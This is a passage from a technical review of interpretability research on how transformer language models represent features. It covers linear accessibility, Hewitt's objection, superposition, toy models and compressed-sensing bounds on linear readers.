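The argument from readers therefore constrains some features more than others. A feature has to be linearly accessible if the network needs its value in the first multiplication, as when a head copies and averages it or a neuron's output has to rise with it. A feature that the network needs only after a hidden layer can stay implicit, as long as the values it is computed from are accessible. The theorem from Saurez and colleagues is consistent with this, since its list of linear interfaces leaves out the MLP input weights. They also conclude, from networks trained with a nonlinear output layer, that such readers permit linear structure but don't require it. Garg and colleagues leave open when linear accessibility is possible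 without linear representation, and how several layers in sequence can use linear representations.

### John Hewitt's objection

John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture alone gives no useful guarantee of linear behaviour. An MLP starts with a matrix multiplication, but this doesn't make the function it computes any more linear. With enough neurons, an MLP can approximate very complicated functions of its input.

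Hewitt argues that an MLP's input matrix discards nothing if it has full rank, because its rows then span the whole stream. A typical MLP has enough rows for this, four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The activation function need not lose anything either. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two neurons with opposite input weights can pass a dot product through unchanged. A layer with 4d neurons could therefore use 2d of them to pass on the whole d-dimensional vector, leaving the other 2d to decode any nonlinear code it contained.

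Hewitt also rejects the inference that, because layers add their outputs to the stream, adding a vector v at one layer changes the stream several layers later by v or by some simple function of v. Every layer in between receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. With exclusive-or, for example, adding one unit of feature a switches the output on if b is absent and off if b is present, so the same vector has opposite effects in different texts.

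In Hewitt's view, the residual stream isn't linear in an interesting way just because it is a sum of the earlier layers' outputs. The current vector in a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of all those outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest, so by the same reasoning every neural network would be linear in that way.

Normalisation, which Hewitt counts among the sources of nonlinearity, acts before the first dot product. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, no linear reader can separate true statements from false ones before normalisation, but one can afterwards.

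An example with two coordinates shows how this is possible. Suppose true statements give the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and false ones give (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both pairs have the average (1, 0), so no linear reader can separate them. RMSNorm divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, which is 1 for the true statements and about 1.58 for the false ones. The first coordinate, which was always 1, is now 1 for true statements and 0.63 for false ones. Because that coordinate was constant, it now depends only on the vector's original length, and a dot product can use it to separate the two groups. A feature therefore has to be linearly accessible in the normalised vector, but not necessarily in the raw stream.

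The note is explicitly not about the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt accepts that a model's log-odds are linear in its last layer's vector, that adding vectors to the residual stream often changes the model's behaviour in the intended way, and that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that pass such additions on. But Hewitt objects that people cite the architecture as a reason to trust these methods, when only the methods' results can justify that trust.

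The objection succeeds in part against the argument from readers. To conclude that a feature is linearly accessible because the first step is a dot product, we must also assume that the network needs the feature at that step. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the case for the assumption has to rest on the resources needed to decode a feature later.

### The cost of decoding late

A neuron can apply its activation function directly to a linearly accessible feature. If a hidden layer must first decode the feature, the decoding uses neurons, and only later layers can use the decoded value. Attention heads have no hidden layer before their queries, keys and values, so a head can copy the exclusive-or of two features only if an earlier MLP has written it to the residual stream.

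Once an MLP has decoded a feature, it adds the result to the residual stream along the neurons' output vectors. Unless the layer re-encodes the value nonlinearly, the feature now has a fixed direction, and every later component can read it with a dot product. A network that uses a feature in many places can therefore decode it just once. This suggests that a nonlinear code would usually last only until the first layer that uses the feature.

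However, a network does not always need an extra layer to use a feature that is not stored linearly. Suppose it must detect when exactly one of a and b is present together with a third feature c. It could compute the exclusive-or of a and b in one layer and combine the result with c in a second. But two neurons in a single layer can also do this, without computing the exclusive-or as a separate value. If each feature is 0 or 1 and s = a + b + 2c, then ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) is 1 when s = 3, which happens only in the case to be detected, and 0 for every other combination. Saving layers is therefore a strong reason to store a feature linearly only when the network needs the feature for several purposes or when no such shortcut exists.

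The packed code t = (⌊Zp⌋ + q) / Z gives an idea of how many neurons late decoding takes. Packing requires a staircase function of p, and unpacking q requires a sawtooth function of t that drops from 1 to 0 each time Zt reaches a whole number. Two ReLU neurons can approximate each jump with a steep ramp, since (ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − ε)) / ε rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to ε. Elhage and colleagues counted two neurons for each straight piece to get their figure of 12 neurons for each of the Z segments.

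Suppose p and q are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A linear code with one number can store p and guess ½ for q, which gives a mean squared error of 1/12 on q. Storing the average of p and q instead gives the same total error. With Z = 3 and perfect jumps, the packed code recovers q exactly and places p in the correct third of its range. Guessing the middle of that third gives a mean squared error of 1/108 on p, a ninth of the linear code's error.

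Ramps make this worse. If p lies halfway up the ramp between the first third and the second, the staircase gives 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. A q of 0.6 then produces t = 1.1/3, which unpacks as a p in the second third and a q of 0.1. Even so, Elhage and colleagues found that the packed code beat linear storage with Z as low as 3 and ramps as wide as 0.1. Three segments need 36 neurons, at 12 each, and they estimate that this is the point where packing becomes worthwhile.

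Packing and unpacking a pair of values takes 36 neurons, a small fraction of the 9,728 in each MLP layer of Domyn Edge. If they were ordinary ReLU neurons, one layer's worth could pack and unpack about 270 pairs, freeing about 270 of the residual stream's 2,560 dimensions. However, each layer that needs to unpack the values for itself would need its own neurons to do so, and attention would scramble the packed numbers whenever it averaged them.

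Elhage and colleagues doubted that models use packing codes widely. The packing and unpacking ramps have to line up, which may be hard to learn by gradient descent, and presumably neither set is much use until the other exists. Their comparison also favoured packing, because it used a single dimension and values that are always present, which is close to the worst case for superposition. Linear codes do much better with many dimensions and rarely active features. They suspected that superposition would have the advantage in large models, but called this "just intuition" and allowed that large-scale packing might be competitive. They also expected that researchers could trace a packing circuit like any other, unless a model did complicated computations without ever unpacking its values, which they thought unlikely.

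### Looking for features that only an MLP can decode

Researchers usually look for nonlinear codes in trained networks by comparing two probes on the same activations, one linear and one with a hidden layer. If only the probe with the hidden layer succeeds, the information is present but not linearly accessible. This result doesn't show whether the network uses the feature or the probe computed it from something else.

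The Othello model is the best example of the second possibility. Neel Nanda describes its history in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. The first researchers to study the model could read the colours of the pieces with a probe that had one hidden layer, but not with a linear one. They could also edit the activation until the probe gave a different board, and the model would then play legal moves for that board. These results looked like significant evidence against linear features. Chris Olah had argued beforehand that some other set of features might be linear, and Nanda found one, which represents whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Editing the activation along these directions also produced legal moves for the edited board, which is some evidence that the model uses them.

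A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. So "black" is the exclusive-or of "mine" and "white to move". If the model stores both linearly, a probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour from them, but a linear probe cannot. The probe with a hidden layer was therefore recovering a real property of the board that the model did not have to represent.

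A similar problem affects comparisons that use the model's own output weights as the linear probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of the unembedding after a small MLP has corrected the activation, minus its accuracy without the correction. It treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the MLP might only be rotating a linear feature into line with the unembedding, which a matrix could also do. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same data would test whether the encoding is linear, both here and in Nadaf's five cases where only an MLP probe worked.

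*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) directly compared linear and nonlinear probes for spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another, in CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. The probes read the position where a caption ends. In early layers, a probe with two hidden layers extracted more than a linear one, but its best score there was 0.214, almost the same as the 0.218 that the same kind of probe got from a bare list of the caption's words. The early advantage, which was gone by layer 10, therefore seems to come from the probe's own computation on information close to the input. The paper concludes that CLIP loses the relation at this position rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

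However, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a concept can stop being linearly readable during training but persist in a nonlinear code that the model still uses, so not every nonlinear code is an artifact of the probe.

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), Yuhang Jiang tested how much networks depend on the linearly readable part of their activations when tracking a changing state, such as how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang removed directions from the activations at one layer, one after another, until no linear probe could read the state better than chance, and then ran the rest of the network on what remained. If later MLPs could decode the state from some nonlinear code, accuracy should have stayed high. Two pretrained models, fine-tuned for these tasks, lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy relative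 to chance or baseline performance, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. So most of what these models used at that layer depended on the linearly readable part. The result does not rule out a nonlinear code that shared those directions, because removing them would have damaged it too. Jiang leaves open how to remove a nonlinearly encoded quantity by itself.

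## Packing many features into nearly orthogonal directions

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B, has room for 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. A language model surely represents more properties of text than that. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that models store information about people with very modest public profiles, and that there are presumably more such people than a model has neurons. If every feature needed its own dimension, the residual stream couldn't represent them all linearly, and a network would benefit from using nonlinear codes instead.

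But most readers can tolerate a small error. Suppose every representation vector has length 1 and also serves as the reading vector for its feature. The interference from an active feature j in the reading of feature i is then the overlap of their vectors, a_i · a_j, times the value of j. So the number of features a stream can hold depends on how much overlap its readers can tolerate, and allowing even a little overlap greatly increases that number.

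### How many directions fit

One way to get nearly perpendicular vectors is to toss coins. Garg and colleagues use this standard construction, in which each of a vector's d entries is 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. Every such vector has length 1. The dot product of two of them is the average of d random signs, most of which cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sums of independent random quantities, limits the chance that they fail to cancel:

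P(|a_i · a_j| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

Among m vectors there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than μ is at most the sum of the chances for the individual pairs (this step is called the union bound), so it is less than

m² exp(−dμ²/2)

If m = exp(dμ²/4), this expression equals 1, and the chance of a bad pair is below 1. Some sequence of coin tosses must then produce no bad pair at all. So there is a set of about exp(dμ²/4) vectors in which no two overlap by more than μ. For d = 4,096:

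| Largest overlap allowed (μ) | dμ²/4 | Vectors guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.56 | about 13 |
| 0.1 | 10.24 | about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 40.96 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The number in the first row is low because the formula only guarantees what coin tossing can achieve. Deliberate arrangements can do better. For example, the 4,096 coordinate vectors are perpendicular, so they don't overlap at all. We can add another 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, which exist because 4,096 is a power of two. Any vector from one set overlaps any vector from the other by exactly 1/64, or about 0.016, so all 8,192 vectors are within the limit of 0.05.

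Doubling the width d squares the guaranteed number of vectors. At μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 780 million vectors in a stream of 8,192 dimensions. In the 2,560 dimensions of Domyn Edge, it guarantees only about 600, fewer than the number of dimensions.

Coin tossing is much closer to the best possible result for typical overlaps than for the largest one. The squared overlap of two random sign vectors is 1/d on average, so a typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a lower bound for any arrangement of m unit vectors in d dimensions. When m is larger than d, their mean squared overlap is at least (m − d) / (d(m − 1)). For 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.0144, compared with 0.0156 for coin tossing.

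*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also uses 1/√d for typical overlaps, and argues that when a model packs many features, its loss depends mainly on the squares of these overlaps. Loss should then be inversely proportional to width. Shi and colleagues report a fit to open language models, with each token in the vocabulary counted as a feature, in which loss was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted power of 1. This is encouraging, but the survey notes that a similar exponent does not show that overlaps cause the loss.

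### Interference from other active features

Suppose k other features are active at some position, each with the value 1. Each adds an overlap to the reading of feature i. With random directions the overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and it is their mean squares that add up. The mean square of the total is k/d, and the typical interference is

√(k/d)

With 50 other active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. An inactive feature then typically reads as 0.11 or −0.11 instead of 0, and an active one as 0.89 or 1.11 instead of 1. (If 50 overlaps of 0.1 all had the same sign, the error would be 5, but guarantees against such worst cases are a separate matter.)

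An error of 0.11 is often acceptable for a component that reads one feature, but it is a serious problem for a layer that reads all of them, because nearly all of them are inactive. If a layer reads 28,000 features, the squared errors add up to about 28,000 × 50/4,096 = 342. A layer that output zero for every feature would be wrong only about the 50 active ones, for a total of 50. By this measure, packing features and reading them with their own vectors is worse than not storing them at all. This is true whenever the features outnumber the dimensions, because with k of m features active in d dimensions, the total is km/d, compared with k for a layer that outputs zero.

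Better reading vectors don't help much. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, no linear reader can remove more than a share d/m of the total error. Here, that limit means the error could fall from 50 to about 43 at best. Giving 4,096 of the features a dimension each and dropping the rest would reduce the error just as much.

A negative bias and a ReLU solve most of the problem. If a neuron computes ReLU(a_i · x − 0.3), a reading of 0.11 becomes −0.19 after the bias, and the ReLU turns it into zero. Because interference from 50 random directions follows a bell curve closely, one can estimate how many inactive features still produce an output:

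| Bias | Inactive features with an output, of 28,000 | Typical output for a feature with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 5,100 | 0.9 |
| −0.2 | 980 | 0.8 |
| −0.3 | 90 | 0.7 |
| −0.5 | fewer than 1 | 0.5 |

The bias weakens active features too. The next weights can compensate by dividing by 0.7 for features that are either fully on or off, but a feature with the value 0.2 becomes zero. The ReLU also doesn't remove the interference in active features. Even so, with a bias of −0.3 and this rescaling, the total squared error falls from 342 to less than 2.

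### The toy models of 2022

The calculation shows that a network could pack features this way. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see whether gradient descent would find such arrangements. Their inputs were artificial lists of feature values. Each feature was zero with probability S, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then had to rebuild x from it, in one of two ways:

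x′ = Wᵀh + b (linear model)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) (ReLU model)

The columns W_i are the representation vectors. They are also the reading vectors, because the network reuses W to rebuild the list. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance I_i.

In one experiment, networks had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model gave the five most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other fifteen, however rarely the features were active. The ReLU model did the same when all features were always active, but it stored more of them as they became rarer. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and when features were very rarely active, every feature shared. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved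 similarly. A smaller version had five features and two dimensions. There, the ReLU model stored two perpendicular features when all were always active, four in opposite pairs when each was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

The loss explains the difference. For the linear model it is roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

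The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows with their overlaps. For independent features, the gain from an extra feature never makes up for the added interference. In the ReLU model, when only feature i is active and has the value 1, the second sum becomes

Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

A negative overlap now adds no error, and neither does a small positive one if the bias outweighs it. When features are rare enough, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one, so this term dominates.

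Shi and colleagues work out by hand the case of two features that point in opposite directions. Each feature is present with probability p, and the two share a single dimension as h = z₁ − z₂. The readers ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) get both features right unless both are present, in which case h = 0 and both seem absent. If p is 0.01, these readers account for 99 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear reader accounts for only half, no matter how rare the features are, because a dot product that gives 1 for the first feature must give −1 for the second, where it should give 0. So these features have a linear representation and a neuron can read them almost perfectly, but they aren't linearly accessible in the strict sense, and a linear probe would score badly on them.

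Three features can share a plane in a similar way, at angles of 120 degrees. Each pair has an overlap of −½, and a ReLU exactly recovers any feature that is active alone, at any strength. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

In comments published with the paper, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported replicating its basic results. The Redwood group added that the conditions under which features share dimensions look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would.

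When the number of dimensions in the toy networks doubled, the number of stored features only doubled, rather than growing exponentially. If each of m features is active with probability p, then about pm are active at once, and the typical interference in d dimensions is √(pm/d). To keep this constant while p stays the same, m can grow only in proportion to d, which is why the growth was linear. The huge numbers in the table of directions are therefore of little use by themselves. With 6 × 10¹⁷ features and 50 active at a time, each feature would occur about once in 10¹⁶ tokens, far more text than any model trains on.

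Realistic feature frequencies still leave room for many features. Elhage and colleagues guessed that their own names make up much less than one in a million tokens. If every feature occurred once in a million tokens, 4,096 dimensions could hold 50 million of them, with 50 active at a time and the same typical interference of 0.11. Random directions would be enough, and no two would overlap by more than about 0.13. But with so many features, false readings are harder to filter out. A bias of −0.5, which let through less than one false reading among 28,000 features, would let through about 150 among 50 million, three times the number of features actually active.

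### A nonlinearity after the read

Packing independent features therefore helps only if a nonlinear step follows the dot product before the small errors accumulate. An MLP neuron applies its nonlinearity right after the dot product. The softmax after the unembedding has a similar effect, since it gives almost no probability to tokens with low scores.

Attention values have no such filter. A head copies the interference along with the feature, and a later MLP has to remove it. Averaging helps a little. If a head attends equally to four positions where the feature is the same but the other active features differ, the interference typically falls by half, from 0.11 to 0.055. Attention heads are the components that most plausibly need features to be linearly accessible, yet they can't remove the interference that packing causes, which is slightly awkward for the argument from readers. But a head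 that copies a few features, rather than reading thousands as a layer does, can usually tolerate an error of 0.11 in each.

A result from Garg and colleagues seems to contradict the toy models. They prove that a bias and an increasing activation function do not significantly raise the number of yes-or-no features a layer can store, if every feature must be readable whichever k features are active. If a neuron's output separates "present" from "absent" in every such case, its dot product must already separate them, because an increasing function never reverses the order of two readings. The two results use different measures of success. Garg and colleagues test whether each reading falls on the right side of a threshold, while the toy models' loss adds up the errors on all features, including small errors in readings that fall on the right side. The nonlinearity helps by preventing thousands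 of absent features from each leaking a little into the next layer, not by making packed features readable.

### Whether interference favours linear codes

An informal argument goes further and takes interference as a reason for features to be linear in the first place. If a stream holds more features than it has dimensions, every reader has to cope with some error e in the activation. A dot product passes the error on unchanged, whatever else the stream contains:

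w · (x + e) = w · x + w · e

The effect of an error on a nonlinear decoder's output depends on the true reading. For example, if the decoder squares its reading, an error of 0.1 changes the result by 0.01 when the true reading is 0, but by 0.61 when it is 3. Nonlinear codes are therefore fragile, and a network with a lot of interference should avoid them.

The code that packs p and q into one number t is about as fragile as the argument implies. With Z = 10, decoding q multiplies an error in t by ten. For example, t = 0.352 decodes to q = 0.52, but t = 0.362 decodes to q = 0.62. In 4,096 dimensions, a single other active feature typically causes an error of 0.016 in t, and thus 0.16 in q. With 50 active features, the error in t is 0.11, which is larger than the 0.1 range for one digit of p, so the decoded q is worthless and the digit is often wrong too. When Elhage and colleagues compared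 packing with linear storage, t had its own dimension and therefore no interference. The code would be much less useful in a network that already uses superposition heavily.

However, the argument doesn't hold for nonlinear codes in general. Suppose a network has to distinguish 150 values of one quantity using vectors no longer than 1. If it spaces them along a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.013 apart, and interference of 0.11 typically shifts a reading by about eight values. Alternatively, it could give value n the angle θ = 2πn/150 and store

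(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

Every vector then has length 1, but neighbours are 0.15 apart. With the same interference in each of the four dimensions, a decoder that picks the nearest point on this curve is usually off by at most one value. The curved code is more robust here, but it needs three extra dimensions and a nonlinear decoder. Gurnee and colleagues saw this advantage in the rippled curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

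A code is fragile when it gives nearly the same activation to very different values. In the packing code, p = 0.29 and q = 0.99 give t = 0.299, while p = 0.30 and q = 0 give t = 0.300. The rippled curve doesn't place such different values this close together. A nonlinear decoder can also remove errors instead of amplifying them, as the ReLU with a negative bias does.

A weaker version of the argument has some experimental support. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks learned to compute an exclusive-or from continuous inputs, with varying amounts of noise added to the inputs during training. More noise led to representations with lower curvature near the centres of the classes. But beyond a certain noise level the curvature became negative, so the surface bent like a saddle instead of becoming flat. Interference from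 other stored features might also affect a network differently than input noise does.

The argument is also partly circular. The figure of 0.11 depends on the other 50 features being fixed vectors that add up, which means they already have linear representations. Interference therefore explains, at most, why a fragile code would do badly in a stream where most features are linear. That could help keep a network linear, but it doesn't explain why the network would become linear in the first place.

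### Correlated features

These calculations all assume that features are active independently of one another. In real text they aren't, which changes what a purely linear reader can do. For example, German nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and the three genders can be represented by vectors of length √(2/3) in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of a noun's gender vector with itself is 2/3, and with either of the other two it is −1/3. Adding 1/3 to each dot product gives exactly 1 for the noun's own gender and 0 for the others. A linear reader can therefore recover three features from two dimensions without a ReLU, because exactly one of them is always present and so any two determine the third.

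*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (March 2026) calls this linear superposition. It shows that when features vary together closely enough to fill no more dimensions than the network has, a linear model can reconstruct all of them perfectly, with interference proportional to the signal. In the German example, when each gender is measured from its average value, a third of every correct reading comes from interference from the other two features, so filtering it out would make the reading worse.

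In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested simple correlations. Their networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that always occurred together and opposite directions for features that never occurred together. If there was no room for both features in a correlated pair, the network merged them into one. The autoencoder that produced the circle of months was trained on the much richer correlations between words in Wikipedia. By the study's cut-off, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words in an 800-dimensional version, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. So real correlations reduce the need for a nonlinearity, but most of the words this network stored still needed one.

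The two mechanisms can work together on a single word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent directions. The network could hardly reconstruct one of these words when it received the word alone. It did much better on real passages, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" low.

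How much a network relies on correlations also depends on how it is trained. Filtering requires each stored feature to have a vector of length close to 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. Exploiting correlations requires a sum no larger than the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours exploiting correlations. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

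A component that relies on correlations like these is partly reading the context. Its dot product is accurate as long as words appear in their usual contexts, but a passage that mentions the Beatles among unrelated words provides little of the context it needs.

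## How many features a linear reader can tell apart

Suppose three features share a plane, with representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and only one of them is ever active. If the activation is (0.6, 0.8), the third feature must be present with the value 1, since neither of the others could have produced this vector. But no dot product can report this accurately. Because a₃ = 0.6 a₁ + 0.8 a₂, every reading vector b satisfies

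b · a₃ = 0.6 (b · a₁) + 0.8 (b · a₂)

A vector that reads 0 for the first two features therefore reads 0 for the third as well. The best compromise reads 0.42 for each of the first two and 0.58 for the third, so it is off by 0.42 on all three.

So a network with linear readers needs more dimensions to represent the same features than one with a nonlinear decoder. How many more depends on whether the readers must work for every combination of active features or only for typical ones.

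### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums when most of the numbers are zero. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others worked out its central results around 2006. Call a list k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Then there is a d × m matrix A, with d equal to k log(m/k) up to a constant factor, such that every k-sparse list z can be recovered exactly from the activation x = Az.

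The standard decoder picks the list z′ whose absolute values have the smallest sum, out of all the lists that would produce the activation (Az′ = x). In the example above, (0.6, 0.8) could come from the list (0, 0, 1), with a sum of 1, or from (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a sum of 1.4. No other list has a sum as small as 1, so the decoder correctly picks (0, 0, 1).

This can work only if no two k-sparse lists give the same activation. The difference between two such lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so A must not send any nonzero list of that kind to zero. The usual proofs assume slightly more, that A roughly preserves the Euclidean length of all such lists. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that random matrices do this with high probability once d is of order k log(m/k).

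The decoder finds its answer by iteration, because no formula gives it in one step. A common algorithm starts with a guess that every feature is zero. It computes the activation that this guess would produce, subtracts it from the real activation, and takes the dot product of the difference with every representation vector. It then uses these dot products to adjust the guess, sets small entries to zero, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

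Each round is two matrix multiplications and a threshold, which is roughly what an MLP layer does. But each round updates an estimate for every feature, so with a million features and one neuron per estimate, it would take about a hundred times as many neurons as an MLP layer of Domyn Edge has. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can run iterative decoders of this kind. The proof concerns recovery problems given in the model's prompt, so it doesn't show that trained models decode their own residual streams this way.

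### The bounds for linear reading

Garg and colleagues required every feature to be linearly accessible, within an error ε, for every k-sparse z with entries between −1 and 1. They proved that d of order k² log m is enough, and that d must be at least of order (k² / log k) log(m/k). These bounds nearly match, and they show that the number of dimensions needed for linear readers grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, rather than in proportion to it as in compressed sensing.

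The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses each representation vector as its own reading vector. If no two vectors overlap by more than μ, then k active features cause an error of at most kμ, so setting μ to ε/k keeps the error within ε. Vectors with random signs achieve this with a dimension of order (log m)/μ², which is k² (log m)/ε². The dimension grows as k² because doubling k halves the permitted overlap, and halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions.

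The lower bound is harder to prove, because it has to cover every choice of reading vectors:

1. Put all the dot products b_i · a_j in a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The rank of the table is at most d, because it is the product of two matrices that meet in d dimensions.
2. Suppose some row has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active, their interference adds up to more than ε, so a valid scheme can't have such a row.
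3. By a theorem of Noga Alon from 2003, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too low, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
4. Draw a link between any two features that interfere this much. Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks of links, says how many links there must be if every group of that size contains one. There are so many that some row has 2k large entries, which contradicts step 2.

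If k is less than √m, the same lower bound holds for yes-or-no features even when each reading only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, which may differ between features. A bias and an increasing activation function therefore hardly help. The proof works as before once each reading vector is rescaled to give 1 when only its own feature is present. The threshold must then be below 1, so k interfering features that each contribute more than 1/k push an absent feature's reading over it. The theorem does not cover gated neurons, which multiply two readings, and Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open question.

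### A million features, fifty at a time

Let m be 1,000,000, k be 50 and the permitted error be 0.5, so that a feature with the value 1 reads above 0.5 and an absent one below. The permitted overlap is then μ = 0.5/50 = 0.01. For coin-tossed vectors to have an even chance of meeting this limit, the proof needs

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln 2) = 20,000 × 28.3 ≈ 566,000

This is a poor return, because with a million dimensions every feature could have its own.

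Choosing the vectors deliberately works much better. One method arranges 44,521 dimensions in a grid of 211 columns and 211 rows and assigns each feature a different quadratic function with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 210. For each column number, the function's remainder after division by 211 gives a row, which selects one cell per column. The feature's vector has the entry 1/√211 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Because 211 is prime, two different quadratics agree in at most two columns, so their vectors overlap by at most 2/211. Fifty such overlaps add up to at most about 0.47. There are 9.4 million of these functions, more than enough for a million features.

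The lower bound of Garg and colleagues contains an unknown constant, but another result gives a rough figure for the number of dimensions needed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the lower bound on the mean squared overlap of unit vectors, (m − d) / (d(m − 1)), also applies to the interference between pairs of features, whichever reading vectors one chooses, as long as each gives 1 for its own feature. Here that bound is close to 1/d. A reader that separates present from absent in every case can't have 50 interfering entries of the same sign that average more than about 1/50. This limit keeps its mean squared interference below about 1/2,400. Since the mean squared interference must also be at least about 1/d, the stream needs at least about 2,400 dimensions.

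All these figures are for readers that work for every possible active set, and there are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million. Vompa asked instead how many dimensions it takes if the active set is fixed and the representation vectors are random. The chance that even one of the m readings is off by more than ε is then at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

Without the factor 2/δ, the formula gives 8k ln m, or about 5,500 dimensions. At that width the typical interference is about 0.095, and roughly one active set in seven would cause at least one error among the million readings. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the full formula gives about 7,600 dimensions.

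| Decoder | Active sets it handles | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, coin-tossed vectors | All | About 566,000 |
| Linear, vectors from quadratics | All | 44,521 |
| Linear, any vectors whatsoever | All | At least about 2,400 |
| Linear, random vectors | Typical ones | About 5,500 |
| Nonlinear | All | About 500, before constants |

A guarantee for every active set requires so many dimensions because it must cover the unluckiest sets. With random vectors in 5,500 dimensions, an absent feature would have a reading of about 2.8 instead of 0 if the 50 active features were the ones that overlap with it most. A random set of 50 features would almost never include more than one of those 50. Features don't occur at random in real texts either, but training can reduce the overlap between features that often occur together, and it doesn't have to separate features that never do. The figure for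 typical sets is therefore probably the better guide to how many dimensions a network needs, although someone trying to fool the network could search for the unlucky sets.

### Representation vectors and reading vectors

In the constructions above, each feature's representation vector is also its reading vector. Garg and colleagues proved that the two can be almost perpendicular. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, one starts with nearly perpendicular vectors c₁, …, c_m of length 1 and adds two new dimensions, with unit vectors p and q. Then let

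a_i = c_i + λp and b_i = c_i + λq

Since p and q are perpendicular to each other and to all the c's, b_i · a_j equals c_i · c_j, and every reading is unchanged. But with λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its reading vector is 1/(1 + λ²) = 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The cosine between the representation vectors of any two features is about 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees, so someone who compared only those vectors would think the features were almost indistinguishable.

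A high cosine between two representation vectors is therefore not in itself evidence of interference, and a vector that steers a model well may not work well as a probe.

Such codes need long vectors, and the ones above have a length of about 3.2. Garg and colleagues showed that if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². If all the vectors have length 1 and the error is small, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and different features are nearly perpendicular. Trained networks probably use much less extreme codes than the ones above, because with 50 active features, the shared part of the activation would have a length of 150, compared with about 7 for the rest, and normalisation would shrink every reading accordingly.

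For a given set of representation vectors, Borobia and colleagues give the reading vectors with the smallest total squared interference:

b_i = Σ⁻¹ a_i / h_i, where Σ = AAᵀ and h_i = a_i · (Σ⁻¹ a_i)

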